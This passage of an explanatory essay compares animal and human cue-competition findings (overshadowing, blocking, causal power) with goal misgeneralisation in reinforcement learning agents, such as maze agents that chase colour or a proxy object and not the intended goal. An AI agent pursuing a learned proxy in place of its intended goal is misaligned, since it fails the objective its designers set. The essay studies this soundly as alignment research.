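Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, the agent generally went to the gem. It seemed to have learned to pursue the colour rather than the intended shape.

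Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, investigated this by training over 1,000 agents and testing them in more than 10 million episodes. They first found that the software shrinks each original image before the agent receives it, which made the line disappear about half the time but the gem only about a fifth of the time. They removed this difference by building a smaller maze with objects in pure colours. The first agent they trained there still preferred the yellow gem.

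They then trained 100 agents in the same way, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the training mazes. Most agents preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but many preferred the line when it was green. A general preference for colour over shape can't explain this difference, because green was as new to the agents as red.

The explanation is that a computer stores each pixel's colour as three numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow is red and green together. An agent can therefore find a yellow line by its red value, its green value or both. One that relies on the green channel can detect a green line and a yellow gem but can barely detect a red line. It would choose the gem over the red line and appear to prefer colour, but it might choose the green line over the gem and appear to prefer shape. The textured backgrounds differed across the channels,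 which probably explains why red and green lines gave such different results. On a plain black background the results were much more similar, and agents choosing between a red and a green line split roughly evenly.

If the green channel explains the original result, agents that prefer green lines to red lines should also prefer yellow gems to red lines. They tended to, but one preference explained only 56% of the variation in the other. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem. An agent relying only on the green channel would have chosen the gem, so this one had probably learned something about shape as well. The green channel therefore seems to explain much, but not all, of the apparent preference for colour.

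The random seed also produced rare exceptions. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. The researchers caution that their mazes were very simple and agents trained on more varied images might develop real preferences for colour or shape.

A feature's salience therefore depends on the network's architecture and input format, and a person's description of the feature is a poor guide to it. "Yellow" is one property to a person, but this agent received it as two separate numbers. The relative salience of colour and shape also varies between experiments, and shape outweighed colour in Brown and Young's. Predicting which feature an agent will pursue would require measuring how easily its network can extract each feature from the input it receives.

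### Learned but not used

A weak response to an overshadowed cue can mean that the animal learned little about the cue, or that it learned about the cue but does not act on what it learned. To tell these apart, experimenters have trained the animal and then presented the overshadowing cue alone, without the outcome, until the animal stops responding to it. In the running example, this would mean showing the wall without the coin or the reward. The original Rescorla–Wagner rule predicts that the coin's strength would stay at 0.2, because the coin is absent from these trials. But Schachtman, Kasprow and colleagues cite several studies from the 1980s in which animals responded more strongly to the overshadowed cue after this treatment, and Urcelay and Miller found the same. Denniston, Savastano and colleagues (2003) found that an overshadowed cue did not at first block conditioned responding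 to a new cue, but did after this treatment.

This suggests that the animals had learned about the overshadowed cue all along, as Miller's comparator hypothesis predicts. They may instead have learned more about it during the extra trials, as the revised Rescorla–Wagner rule allows. Urcelay and Miller argue that their full results, which also cover weak contingencies, fit an extended comparator hypothesis and not the newer learning rules.

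People can also learn about a cue without showing that they have. In an experiment by Schmidt and De Houwer, 139 people pressed keys to report the colour of words and shapes. Some saw each word inside a particular shape, and the pair appeared in the same colour 80% of the time. Nobody told them to look for this pattern. When the words and shapes later appeared separately, they showed no sign of overshadowing compared with people who had trained on words or shapes alone. Overshadowing did appear when the researchers told people to learn which cues went with which colours. Schmidt and De Houwer conclude that people learn both associations but reason that a second cue may be unnecessary if the first already predicts the colour.

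A network's behaviour also doesn't show whether it failed to learn a feature or learned it without using it. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues found that shuffling the harder features did not affect the network's output. This showed that the network did not use those features, but its hidden layers could still have encoded them. They also proved that in a network with a single hidden layer, the weights for the harder feature barely move from their starting values, which supports a failure to learn in that simple case.

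Larger networks can encode much more than they use. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) tested this by training different parts of the same network on either clean images or images containing a shortcut, such as a small digit in the corner that nearly always matched the label. They divided each of four types of network into six blocks, the last being the layer that turns features into a classification. The shortcut greatly increased errors in some cases. One network misclassified 7.2% of clean test images after training on clean data, but 52.4% after training on images with the digit.

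They then tested networks in which only the final layer learned from clean data, while the other five blocks learned from images with the shortcut. In their main experiments, this removed between about 67% and 88% of the extra error. Most of the information needed to classify the images correctly was therefore still in the earlier blocks, but a final layer trained on images with the shortcut did not use it. The rest of the extra error came from features that the earlier blocks had lost or no longer encoded in a form the final layer could use. The networks had already trained on a large collection of ordinary photographs, so they had learned many useful features before training on the shortcut. A network trained from scratch might encode fewer of them.

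The shortcut depended on multiple blocks. The early and middle blocks contributed most to encoding it, and the last blocks contributed most to the neglect of the intended features. The location also varied with the kind of shortcut. Networks generally encoded the corner digit in earlier blocks than a person's gender, which served as a shortcut for hair colour in photographs of celebrities.

The animals' responses to the overshadowed cue recovered without any new pairings of that cue with the outcome, whereas retraining the final layer needed new examples in which the shortcut no longer predicted the label. In a linear model, training on the wall without reward would reduce the wall's weight but leave the coin's unchanged, as in the original Rescorla–Wagner rule.

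The distinction also affects what counts as goal misgeneralisation under Shah, Varma and colleagues' definition, which requires that a little further tuning could make the agent pursue the intended goal. An agent that encodes the coin but does not act on it could meet this condition fairly easily, since its later layers would only have to use information they already receive. An agent whose network never learned to detect the coin would first have to learn a new feature, and a little tuning might not be enough.

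## Blocking and the effect of earlier training on later goals

What an agent has already learned can limit what it learns from further tuning. Psychologists study a simple form of this problem in blocking, where an established cue weakens learning about a new one. Even if the two cues are equally salient, this can happen just because the new one was introduced later. In overshadowing, by contrast, learning about a cue is usually weaker because the other cue is more salient.

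### Kamin's experiment

*The elusive nature of the blocking effect*, by Maes, Boddez and colleagues, describes the classic demonstration that Leon Kamin published in 1969. One group of rats repeatedly heard a noise before a foot shock, and then the noise and a light came on together before the shock. A control group received only the training with both cues. When Kamin tested the light alone, the control rats showed strong fear of it and the pretrained rats showed little, although both groups had seen the light before a shock equally often. Pairing a cue with an outcome was therefore not enough for learning. Kamin suggested that the outcome also had to be surprising, and the pretrained rats already expected a shock when they heard the noise.

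In the Rescorla–Wagner rule, prediction error takes the place of surprise. Suppose cues A and B are equally salient, each trial changes a cue's strength by 30% of the error, and λ is 1. Each trial with A alone leaves 70% of the error, so after ten trials A has a strength of 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.97. When B joins A, the remaining error is only about 0.03.

| Trial with A and B together | Error if A came first | B after | Error if A is also new | B after |
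|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.028 | 0.008 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.011 | 0.012 | 0.4 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.005 | 0.013 | 0.16 | 0.468 |
| Eventually | 0 | 0.014 | 0 | 0.5 |

The cues gain equally on these trials, so B gains half of the error that remained when it was introduced. Its associative strength ends near 0.014 instead of 0.5, and further trials can't raise it. Gradient starvation has the same cause, but the easier feature is learned faster within a single stage of training.

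The same could happen in CoinRun. Suppose researchers first trained an agent on levels where the end wall alone brought the reward, and then placed a coin beside the wall. A critic that followed this rule would learn almost nothing about the coin, however easy the coin was to see.

### How dependable is blocking in animals?

*Selectivity in associative learning* (Boddez, Haesen and colleagues, 2014) lists reports of blocking in snails, honeybees, goldfish, rats and people. By then, psychologists treated the ability to explain blocking as a basic test of any theory of learning. It was therefore a surprise when Maes and colleagues reported in 2016 that they had tried to produce blocking in fifteen experiments with mice and rats and found no robust effect.

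The fifteen experiments were all the animal blocking studies that the senior researcher had run or supervised since 2004, except for two early failures whose details the team could not recover. Unlike Kamin's control rats, the control animals had a first phase, with a different cue, so both groups had equal experience of the outcome. The first fourteen experiments followed published procedures closely. The last copied one exactly and used enough animals that it was unlikely to miss a real blocking effect. Maes and colleagues do not deny that blocking exists, but they suggest that journals' preference for positive results may have made it look more robust than it is.

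In *Contemporary associative learning theory predicts failures to obtain blocking* (2017), Soto replied that newer theories predict most of these failures. Ten of the experiments used cues from the same sense, such as two sounds. According to several newer models, animals tend to treat similar cues as a single new whole when they occur together. What an animal has learned about A then transfers only partly to the combination of A and B, so some prediction error remains and blocking is weaker. In three of the other experiments, the control animals hardly responded to the test cue, which left no room for the blocked animals to respond less. In the remaining two failures, both in mice, a light should have blocked a tone. Soto thinks these could be due to chance, or to the mice finding the tone more noticeable than the light. He also points out that the evidence for the Rescorla–Wagner model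 has always included overshadowing and several other forms of cue competition, as well as blocking.

Maes, Krypotos and colleagues rejected this explanation in *Failures to replicate blocking are surprising and informative*. Other laboratories had often reported blocking with two cues from the same sense. The models that Soto cites predict a complete absence of blocking only if animals treat the pair entirely as a whole, and they have no rule for predicting when this will happen. In five of the ten disputed experiments, the researchers had recorded responses during training. If learning about A had transferred poorly, responding should have dropped when B was added, but they found no significant drop. They also knew of no study in rodents that had tested whether using cues from the same sense weakens blocking.

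Their statistical argument is less conclusive. They estimated that each of the ten experiments had at least a 70% chance of detecting an effect as large as those in similar published studies, so the chance of all ten missing it was less than 0.01%. But if journals are more likely to publish positive results, the true effects are probably smaller than the published ones, and the ten failures are less surprising. Blocking would then still be real, but harder to produce than the published studies suggest.

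Closely spaced trials weaken blocking as well as overshadowing, but Kang, Reverte and colleagues found that control over the trials can restore blocking (*Agency rescues competition for credit assignment among predictive cues*, 2021). In each pair of rats, one started every trial by poking its nose into a port, while its partner passively received the same lights, sounds and sugar water at the same times. With eight rats in each group and short gaps between trials, a light that already predicted sugar water blocked learning about a sound only in the rats that started their own trials.

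In another of their experiments, cue competition and simple frequency predicted opposite results. Sound X was followed by sugar on 75% of its training trials, but it always played with a light that was followed by sugar every time it appeared alone. Sound Y was followed by sugar on only 25% of its trials, and it always played with a light that was never followed by sugar when it appeared alone. Adding X to its light therefore lowered the chance of sugar by 25 percentage points (a conditional ΔP of −0.25), while adding Y to its light raised it by the same amount (0.25). The rats that started their own trials responded more to Y, while the passive rats responded about equally to both. The passive rats did at least as well on a harder task, in which a pair of cues had the opposite meaning to either cue alone, so the difference was not simply due to poorer attention or ability.

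Starting a trial did not let a rat choose the cue or affect the reward, so rats with control had no extra evidence about which cue mattered. Kang and colleagues suggest that control may increase the effect of positive prediction errors on learning, so the established cue gains strength faster and blocks a new one more effectively. Their simulations of this idea reproduced the basic effects, but also predicted that rats with control would respond more strongly overall, and the real rats did not. Neither the Rescorla–Wagner rule nor ordinary gradient descent gives a special role to who starts a trial.

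### Failed learning or an inference?

*Three Ways That Non-associative Knowledge May Affect Associative Learning Processes* (Thorwart and Livesey, 2016) gives an example of blocking in people. Participants see records of what a patient ate and whether an allergic reaction followed. First they learn that apples cause a reaction. Then they see that apples eaten with beans cause one, and so do carrots eaten with dates. They usually rate beans as a less likely cause than carrots or dates, although all three foods came before a reaction equally often.

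On the associative reading, participants failed to learn about the beans because the apples already predicted the reaction. The link between the beans and the reaction stayed weak, and participants based their ratings on its strength.

Under the reasoning interpretation, participants remember what happened and draw a conclusion from it. If beans caused reactions, beans and apples together should have caused a worse reaction than apples alone. The reaction was no worse, so beans are not a cause. This argument works only if participants believe that two causes together produce a larger effect than either alone (additivity), and if the reaction could have been worse.

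Lovibond, Been and colleagues tested this in 2003, in *Forward and backward blocking of causal judgment is enhanced by additivity*, by first teaching people about other foods. Some people learned that two foods that each caused a reaction caused a stronger one together, while others learned that the combined reaction was no stronger. Those who had learned that effects add up showed more blocking later. In earlier experiments where colours signalled an electric shock, reported in *Backward and forward blocking in human electrodermal conditioning*, Mitchell and Lovibond found blocking only when the instructions suggested that two signals together would bring a double shock.

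The food experiment had a weakness, because the people who learned that effects add up had also seen that reactions could be stronger than those in the blocking trials, and this alone might have increased blocking. *Outcome Additivity and Outcome Maximality Influence Cue Competition in Human Causal Learning*, by Beckers, De Houwer and colleagues, separated the two explanations. In its first experiment, 93 students saw reactions of strength 5 and 10 before the blocking trials, which used only strength 5 for some students and only strength 10 for others. Blocking was much stronger with reactions of strength 5. This makes sense if people reason, because when one food already causes the worst reaction they have seen, they can't tell whether a second food adds anything. The Rescorla–Wagner rule predicts the opposite, because a larger outcome lets the control foods gain more associative strength,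 which increases the difference between them and the blocked food.

In a second experiment, 88 students all saw the same range of reactions, and learning that effects add up still greatly increased blocking. The Rescorla–Wagner rule can't explain this either, because under that rule, learning about eggs and bacon in the first phase should not affect how quickly people later learn about cheese and nuts. In a final experiment, participants learned whether effects add up only after the blocking trials, with a similar effect on their ratings. They must have remembered enough about the blocked food to reassess it later, which is hard to explain if blocking is simply a failure to learn.

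Boddez and colleagues also report that people show less blocking when a second task burdens their working memory. This suggests that blocking can take mental effort, though the effort need not be logical reasoning.

None of this shows that people reason this way without prompting. The earlier experiments had compared people who learned that effects add up with people who learned that they do not. *Testing the deductive inferential account of blocking in causal learning* (Livesey, Greenaway and colleagues, 2019), a study of 177 students, added a third group with no prior training. Most people in this group expected two harmful foods to cause a worse reaction together, so they already had the belief that the argument requires. If blocking depended on this belief, training that removed it should have reduced blocking, but blocking was unchanged when the single food came first. Among people with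 no prior training, the strength of the belief was almost unrelated to the amount of blocking (a correlation of 0.03). In a second experiment with 97 students, removing the belief again made no difference, even when another food regularly reminded them that worse reactions were possible.

Encouraging the belief increased blocking and made people more confident in their ratings of the blocked food. Livesey and colleagues therefore suggest that people often judge by the strength of an association but sometimes reason when conditions encourage it. This account fits most of the evidence better than either explanation alone. It fits the shock experiments less well, because people in them showed no blocking when told that effects did not add up.

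The two kinds of learner would also treat CoinRun's fixed reward of 10 differently. If the wall alone already brought the full reward, adding a coin could not increase it, so a learner that reasoned as these participants sometimes do could not conclude from the unchanged reward that the coin was irrelevant. The Rescorla–Wagner rule would still give the coin almost no strength.

### Backward blocking

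Danks and colleagues described the reverse order, called backward blocking, in which people see A and B together, then A alone, and afterwards rate B as not causal. Beckers and colleagues credit David Shanks with demonstrating it in people in 1985.

The basic Rescorla–Wagner rule does not predict backward blocking. If cues A and B are equally salient, each reaches an associative strength of 0.5 during the combined trials. Training with A alone then raises A to 1 and leaves the absent B at 0.5. A revised version of the rule gives a negative learning rate to a cue that is absent but expected. If this rate is −0.15 and the rate for A is 0.3, B loses half as much as A gains and ends at 0.25.

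*Forward and backward blocking in statistical learning* (Nazlı, Ferrari and colleagues, 2024) mentions another solution, the Kalman filter, which tracks how uncertain each estimate is and how the estimates depend on each other. Suppose A and B together bring a reward of 1, and nothing else is known about them. The best estimate for each is 0.5, but if one is higher, the other must be lower by the same amount. Learning that A alone brings a reward of 1 therefore reduces the estimate for B to 0. The filter treats the cues as rival explanations of the reward, although it does not represent either as a cause.

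The evidence from people is mixed. In an experiment with 96 students, Beckers and colleagues found backward blocking only after teaching people that effects add up. Some participants instead learned that food A alone caused no reaction, which raised their ratings of the food that had accompanied it. Teaching people that effects add up made no detectable difference to this increase, and it shouldn't if they were reasoning, because the other food is the only possible cause left either way. These results support the reasoning account. Livesey and colleagues also found no convincing evidence of backward blocking unless people had learned that effects add up, but they found that it was weaker than forward blocking. If people simply reasoned from facts they remembered, the order of those facts should not have mattered so much.

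Nazlı and colleagues found the reverse when people were not trying to learn, with backward blocking but no forward blocking. Participants saw pictures of objects in quick succession and sorted the later object as electronic or not, without being told that the earlier picture predicted the later one. The researchers measured learning by how much faster people sorted an object when it followed its usual partner. They also cite evidence that eight-month-old infants revise what they have learned about absent cues, so instructions and deliberate reasoning are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

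A linear critic in CoinRun would have the same limitation as the basic rule. If it had learned to give the coin and the wall 0.5 each, later training on levels where the coin alone brought the reward would leave the wall at 0.5. The wall's strength would fall only on levels where the wall was present and the reward was smaller than predicted. A deep network uses many of the same weights for different features, so training on the coin might also change its response to the wall, but not necessarily in the right direction.

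### How early goals affect later ones

Brown and Young studied how one stage of training affects the next in reinforcement learning agents. Each agent received images of randomly generated mazes and had to reach an object of a particular colour and shape. Reaching it earned a reward of 1 and ended the episode, while every other step carried a penalty of 0.1. The possible goals were crosses, diamonds, pluses and rings in black, red or blue.

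They first trained one agent on each of these twelve goals for 3 million steps. They then copied each agent eight times and trained one copy on each of the eight red or black goals for another 3 million steps. This produced 108 agents, 96 of them with two stages of training. Another 190 agents trained with various distractors, which are objects that do not affect the reward, bringing the total to 298.

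The tests presented 24 objects, some with a new colour or shape, two at a time. This gave 276 test environments, and each agent played 100 episodes in each. The agents had not been trained to choose between two rewarded objects, so their choices could have been erratic. To check, the researchers used a method designed for rating chess players to give each object a score for each agent. The larger the difference between two scores, the more likely the agent should be to choose the higher-scoring object. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences, even between objects they had never seen together.

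Brown and Young measured how much an agent valued a feature by averaging the scores of all objects with that feature. Values from the first stage often persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. Across the two-stage agents without distractors, features that appeared only in the first goal scored much higher than in comparable agents whose first goal had a different feature. Much of the early value therefore survived, but the second stage may still have reduced it, because the study did not compare the same agents before and after that stage.

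Values learned early could also inhibit new ones. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on a red cross, while its preference for red grew. Red already led the agent towards the reward, so the agent had less to learn from the cross. This resembles blocking, but Kamin's rats first heard the noise alone, while this agent never saw red without a shape. Red therefore shared the credit with the diamond, so one would expect only partial blocking.

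The same pattern appeared on average when the researchers compared agents whose two goals shared a feature and agents whose first goal lacked that feature. This comparison is close to the control that Maes and colleagues used, because both sets of agents had earlier training and only its content differed. Brown and Young note that their results are consistent with loss of plasticity, the tendency of networks to learn less readily after earlier training. But a general loss of plasticity should affect both sets, so it would not explain the difference between them.

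The order of the goals also mattered when they shared a feature. Agents often valued crosses much less if the cross was in the second goal than if it was in the first. Order had no strong effect when the goals had nothing in common. The training records fit this explanation too. Performance often dropped briefly when the goal changed, but some agents showed no drop because the new goal had a feature they already pursued.

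### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young then tried to predict these preferences from the training history alone. Their method, called latent policy gradients, simulates training with ten numbers in place of the network's 4.8 million parameters. These numbers, the latent variables **w**, determine how much the agent values each colour and shape. An object's value is the sum of the values of its features,

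v = φ · S**w**

where φ is a list with a 1 for each feature the object has and a 0 for each one it lacks. The matrix S describes how readily the agent learns about each feature and how much training on one feature affects another. The probability that the agent reaches the goal is σ(v) = eᵛ/(1 + eᵛ).

Simulated training changes **w** to increase this probability. The objective also includes a term that rewards some randomness, with a weight of τ, which stops the goal's value from growing forever. When there is no distractor, each update is proportional to

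(1 − τv) σ(v)(1 − σ(v)) Sᵀφ

The first bracket acts like the shared prediction error in the Rescorla–Wagner rule. It shrinks as the goal's total value rises and reaches zero when v = 1/τ, regardless of which features contributed that value. Brown and Young point out the resemblance and note that their method also predicts blocking and overshadowing.

The method has a simple geometrical interpretation. Many settings of **w** give the goal a value of 1/τ, and together they form a flat surface called a hyperplane. Training moves **w** at right angles to this surface, so if it continues long enough, **w** stops at the nearest point on the surface. Mathematicians call this a projection. A new goal has a different surface, and the next stage projects **w** onto that one from wherever the last stage ended. In symbols, a completed stage gives

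**w**ₙₑw = **w** + [(1/τ − v) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] Sᵀφ

An example with equal saliences shows how this produces both persistence and inhibition. Suppose S has no effect, so that **w** contains the feature values themselves, τ is 1, and all the values start at 0. Each stage then raises the values of the goal's colour and shape by equal amounts until they add up to 1.

| Training | Red | Cross | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
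| Red cross | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Red ring only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

After training on the red cross, red has a value of 0.5, so the red ring starts halfway to its final value. Red and the ring each gain 0.25, so the ring ends at half the value it would have reached without the earlier training. The cross keeps its value of 0.5 because it is absent from the second stage. A learner that showed backward blocking would lower the cross's value, because red now accounts for more of the reward.

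The earlier goal can remain more attractive than the later one. In this example, the red ring ends with a value of 1 and the red cross with 1.25. Given a choice between them, the agent would pick the red cross about 56% of the time, although its latest training rewarded only the red ring. Reversing the two stages would swap the values of the cross and the ring. If the goals shared no feature, all their features would end at 0.5 in either order, which is consistent with the lack of strong order effects in the real agents.

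Features were not equally salient to the real agents. In the fitted model, the effective learning rate was 8.9 for crosses, 6.1 for rings, 4.5 for red and 1.6 for black, the colour of the maze walls. The model used 57 adjustable numbers, shared across all 298 agents. Brown and Young compared its predictions with those of simpler models, using a loss that measures how far the predicted choice probabilities were from the observed ones.

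| Method | Fitted to all agents | Fitted to one-stage agents, tested on two-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Same method, ignoring order | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| Same method, last stage only | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Equal probability for each outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |

The full method predicted the preferences of two-stage agents fairly well even when fitted only to one-stage agents. The version that used only the last stage did much worse, so earlier training mattered. But the version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well as the full method when both were fitted to all the agents.

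One likely reason is that order should matter mainly when two different goals share a feature, as they did for only 40 of the 96 two-stage agents without distractors. Even then, order may change the values only modestly. If the agent in the example trained on the red cross and red ring together, red would end at about 0.67 and each shape at 0.33. When the cross came first, red ended at 0.75, the cross at 0.5 and the ring at 0.25. Red would still limit what the agent learned about the shapes if they were trained together, so the success of the version that ignores order is not evidence against cue competition. It does suggest that the order of training explains only a small part of these agents' preferences.

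The evidence comes from a single network architecture, training algorithm and type of maze, with at most two stages of training. The model also assumes that an object's value is the sum of its features' values, which may not hold for more complex goals. Brown and Young trained each agent with only one random seed. Ramanauskas and Şimşek had found that agents differing only in their seed could prefer different objects, so a single case such as the blue diamond agent could partly reflect chance, though the averages across many training histories are more reliable.

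Brown and Young also suggest that much longer training might make salience and earlier values less important. Their model would not predict this for an agent that kept training on the same goal without distractors. Once the goal's value reached 1/τ, the updates would stop and the old values would remain.

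## Causal power and what reward data can show about its cause

Brown and Young used the rewards their agents had received to predict what the agents would value. They didn't have to ask whether a valued feature had produced those rewards. That kind of question is central to the leading causal theory of human learning. In *From Covariation to Causation*, Cheng (1997) proposed that people use contingencies as evidence to estimate something they can't observe, the power of a cause to produce its effect. She compared this to how the kinetic theory explains Boyle's law, and the conditions under which the law holds, by supposing that a gas consists of tiny moving particles. She claimed only that people reason in line with a qualitative version of her theory, not that they know its mathematics.

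### Deriving causal power

The causal power *q* of a candidate cause *c* is the probability that *c*, when present, produces its effect *e*, independently of other causes. All other causes of *e* together form the background. When *c* is absent, only the background can produce *e*, so the base rate *b* = P(e|not c) measures the background's influence.

When *c* is present, the effect fails to occur only if *c* and the background both fail to produce it. If they act independently, this happens with probability (1 − q)(1 − b), so

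P(e|c) = 1 − (1 − q)(1 − b) = b + q − qb

Subtracting *b* from both sides gives ΔP = q(1 − b), and therefore

q = ΔP / (1 − P(e|not c))

The denominator is the share of occasions on which the effect would not have happened anyway. *c* can make a visible difference only on those occasions.

A preventive cause needs a different formula. The effect occurs only if the background produces it and *c* fails to stop it, so P(e|c) = b(1 − p), where *p* is the power to prevent. This gives p = −ΔP / P(e|not c). Suppose 8 of 8 untreated patients have headaches, against 6 of 8 who took a drug. ΔP is −0.25 and the drug's preventive power is 0.25. If a second drug reduces headaches from 4 in 8 to 2 in 8, ΔP is again −0.25, but the drug's power is 0.5, because it prevented half the headaches that would otherwise have occurred. *Psychological and Normative Theories of Causal Power and the Probabilities of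 Causes* (Glymour, 1998) showed that Cheng's two formulas correspond to standard components of Bayesian networks, called "noisy or" and "noisy and" gates.

The formula for generative power assumes that background causes don't prevent the effect, that they act independently of *c*, and that they are equally common with and without *c*. A barometer violates the last assumption, because the pressure falls whenever the needle does. Cheng and Novick (2005) use a barometer in *Constraints and Nonconstraints in Causal Learning* to show how a cause with no power can have a large contingency. In the earlier diary, storms came on 60% of days with a low needle and 10% of other days. We would expect these rates if the needle had no power and the fall in pressure had a power of 0.56. But applying the formula to the needle also gives 0.5/0.9, or 0.56. The formula can't detect confounding, so a learner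 must know from another source that there is none.

Where the assumptions hold, changing the base rate changes contingency but not power. The following example shows this for a cause with a power of 0.5.

| Base rate | Rate with the cause | ΔP | Power from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | undefined |

Someone who learned the contingency of 0.5 in the first context and added it to the base rate of 0.8 in the third would predict the effect with probability 1.3, which is impossible. Rescorla–Wagner strengths have the same problem, because with a single cue and equal learning rates they converge to ΔP.

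### When a contingency of zero settles nothing

The last row of the table describes something that happened to Cheng. A doctor tested her for food allergies by making a grid of scratches on her back and putting a different food on each one. Hives broke out at every spot. Scratches without food also produced hives, which showed that she was allergic to the scratches themselves. The contingency was therefore zero for every food, yet the doctor did not conclude that Cheng could eat them all. The scratches alone were enough to cause hives at every spot, so the test could not show whether any of the foods would cause them too. In the formula, ΔP and 1 − b are both zero, which gives 0/0, an undefined value.

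With preventive causes, the data are instead uninformative when the effect never occurs even without the cause. If nobody in either group of a drug trial has a headache, ΔP is again zero, but we can't tell from the trial whether the drug relieves headaches.

Cheng cites experiments in which people made this distinction. When the effect occurred only sometimes, and equally often with and without the candidate, they judged that the candidate was not a cause. When the effect always occurred, people who had the option of saying they were uncertain did so. Without that option, their ratings averaged about midway between "cause" and "not a cause". The basic Rescorla–Wagner rule gives the candidate a strength of zero in both situations once learning has settled.

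A similar ceiling weakened blocking in the food experiment by Beckers and colleagues.

### Do people's judgements follow causal power?

In a later paper also called *From Covariation to Causation*, Buehner, Cheng and Clifford (2003) tested the theory by varying the base rate. They asked 52 students to judge how strongly various rays made viruses mutate, and another 57 how strongly various vaccines prevented disease in rats. Each student saw 15 sets of 16 records, half with the candidate cause and half without, and rated each cause from 0 to 100. In every condition below, the cause changed the rate of the effect by 25 percentage points.

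| Base rate | Power to produce | Mean rating | Power to prevent | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 34 | – | – |
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 46 | 1 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 47 | 0.5 | 59 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 58 | 0.33 | 43 |
| 1 | – | – | 0.25 | 21 |

Ratings rose with the base rate for generative causes and fell for preventive ones, as Cheng's theory predicts. If people judged by ΔP, the ratings in each column would be the same.

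The Rescorla–Wagner rule can produce one of these trends if it learns at different rates from the presence and the absence of the effect. With rates of 0.3 when the effect occurs and 0.8 when it does not, the learned strength of the generative cause rises from 0.11 to 0.47 down the table. But with the same rates, the learned strength of the preventive cause also rises with the base rate, whereas people judged that cause weaker as the base rate rose. In a 2000 critique of Cheng's theory, Lober and Shanks discussed an early report of this experiment and argued that the two cover stories justified swapping the rates. Buehner and colleagues object that this adjustment was made after the fact, and that the rates needed for generative causes would stop the rule from explaining other well-known results. They also point out that Perales and Shanks later found both trends within a single experiment,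 where different cover stories could not explain them.

The experiment also produced evidence against Cheng's theory. In four of the generative conditions the effect always followed the cause, so the cause's power was 1 in each, but the mean rating fell from 89 to 58 as ΔP fell from 1 to 0.25. When a ray made no difference, ratings rose from 9 to 43 as mutations became more common overall. Perales and Shanks replicated both results and took them as support for an associative model by John Pearce, in which animals learn about combinations of cues as wholes.

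Buehner and colleagues attribute the first problem to the wording of the question. "How strongly" could mean how much difference the ray makes among these viruses, many of which mutate anyway, in which case ΔP is the right answer. It could also mean how often the ray would cause a mutation if nothing else did. A statistical method sorted the 109 students into two groups, 56 whose ratings mostly followed power and 53 whose ratings mostly followed ΔP. This suggests that students read the question differently, though the researchers had set the method to form two groups. In a further experiment, they instead asked people to imagine 100 cases without the effect and estimate how many would show it if the cause were introduced. From this and later experiments, they conclude that the departures from causal power came from the experimental procedure and from people misperceiving the data.

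They attribute the ratings of rays that did nothing to misperception. Students' own estimates of the mutation rates implied a small positive contingency, averaging 3.75 percentage points across those conditions. At a base rate of 0.75, a contingency of that size corresponds to a power of only 0.15, but the mean rating was 43. The average may understate the effect of misperception, because the rating scale had no negative values and students who misperceived the contingency in either direction could only have raised the mean rating. Cummins (2014), in *Neural correlates of causal power judgments*, is more sceptical of theories of this kind. She holds that people's estimates typically diverge from them because people rely on beliefs about mechanisms and on whatever they happen to retrieve from memory.

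### Does a cause keep its power in a new context?

Luhmann and Ahn criticised Cheng's theory on different grounds in 2005. They argued that if every event has sufficient causes, a cause that meets all of Cheng's assumptions must produce its effect either always or never. A power of 0.5 would then indicate that some assumption had failed, and the learner should withhold judgement.

Cheng and Novick reply with an example. Suppose dried orange peel always repels beetles and no other fruit peel does, but someone tests whether citrus peel repels them. Three bags of orange peel work and three bags of lemon peel do not. Citrus peel therefore has a power of 0.5, although nothing random happened and no other cause interfered. Luhmann and Ahn would say that the citrus peel was confounded with orange peel. Cheng and Novick answer that "orange peel" is a better description of the candidate cause, not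 a second cause. Anyone who counted it as a second cause would expect 75% of the citrus bags to work, but only half did.

This reply keeps intermediate powers but weakens the claim that power carries over to new contexts. The 0.5 depends on the proportion of citrus bags that hold oranges, and it would be 0 in a shop that sells only lemons. Cheng and Novick accept that such estimates carry over only if the hidden factors are equally common in both places. They add that people have to risk assuming this all the time. For example, a traveller in a new country assumes that soap kills germs there, although something in the water might affect whether it does.

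In *When Is a Cause the "Same"?*, Liljeholm and Cheng (2007) tested what people expect to stay constant. Fifty students saw results from two 24-patient studies of headache as a side effect of allergy medicines. Medicine A was given alone in the first study and with medicine B in the second. The students then judged whether B causes headaches. A student who saw no change between the studies had no reason to blame B, so the answers showed what the students counted as a change.

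For half the students, the number of patients with headaches went from 16 to 22 in the first study and from 0 to 18 in the second. ΔP rose from 0.25 to 0.75, but the power was 0.75 both times, and 18 of the 25 students said that B did not cause headaches. For the other half, ΔP stayed at 0.25 while the power changed, and only 5 of 25 said that B did not cause headaches. In a second experiment, 30 students saw three studies of a single medicine, and ΔP was 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 in both groups. The students were asked whether the medicine interacted with something that differed between the studies. In the group where the power was constant, 5 of 15 said yes, compared with 13 of 15 in the group where it varied.

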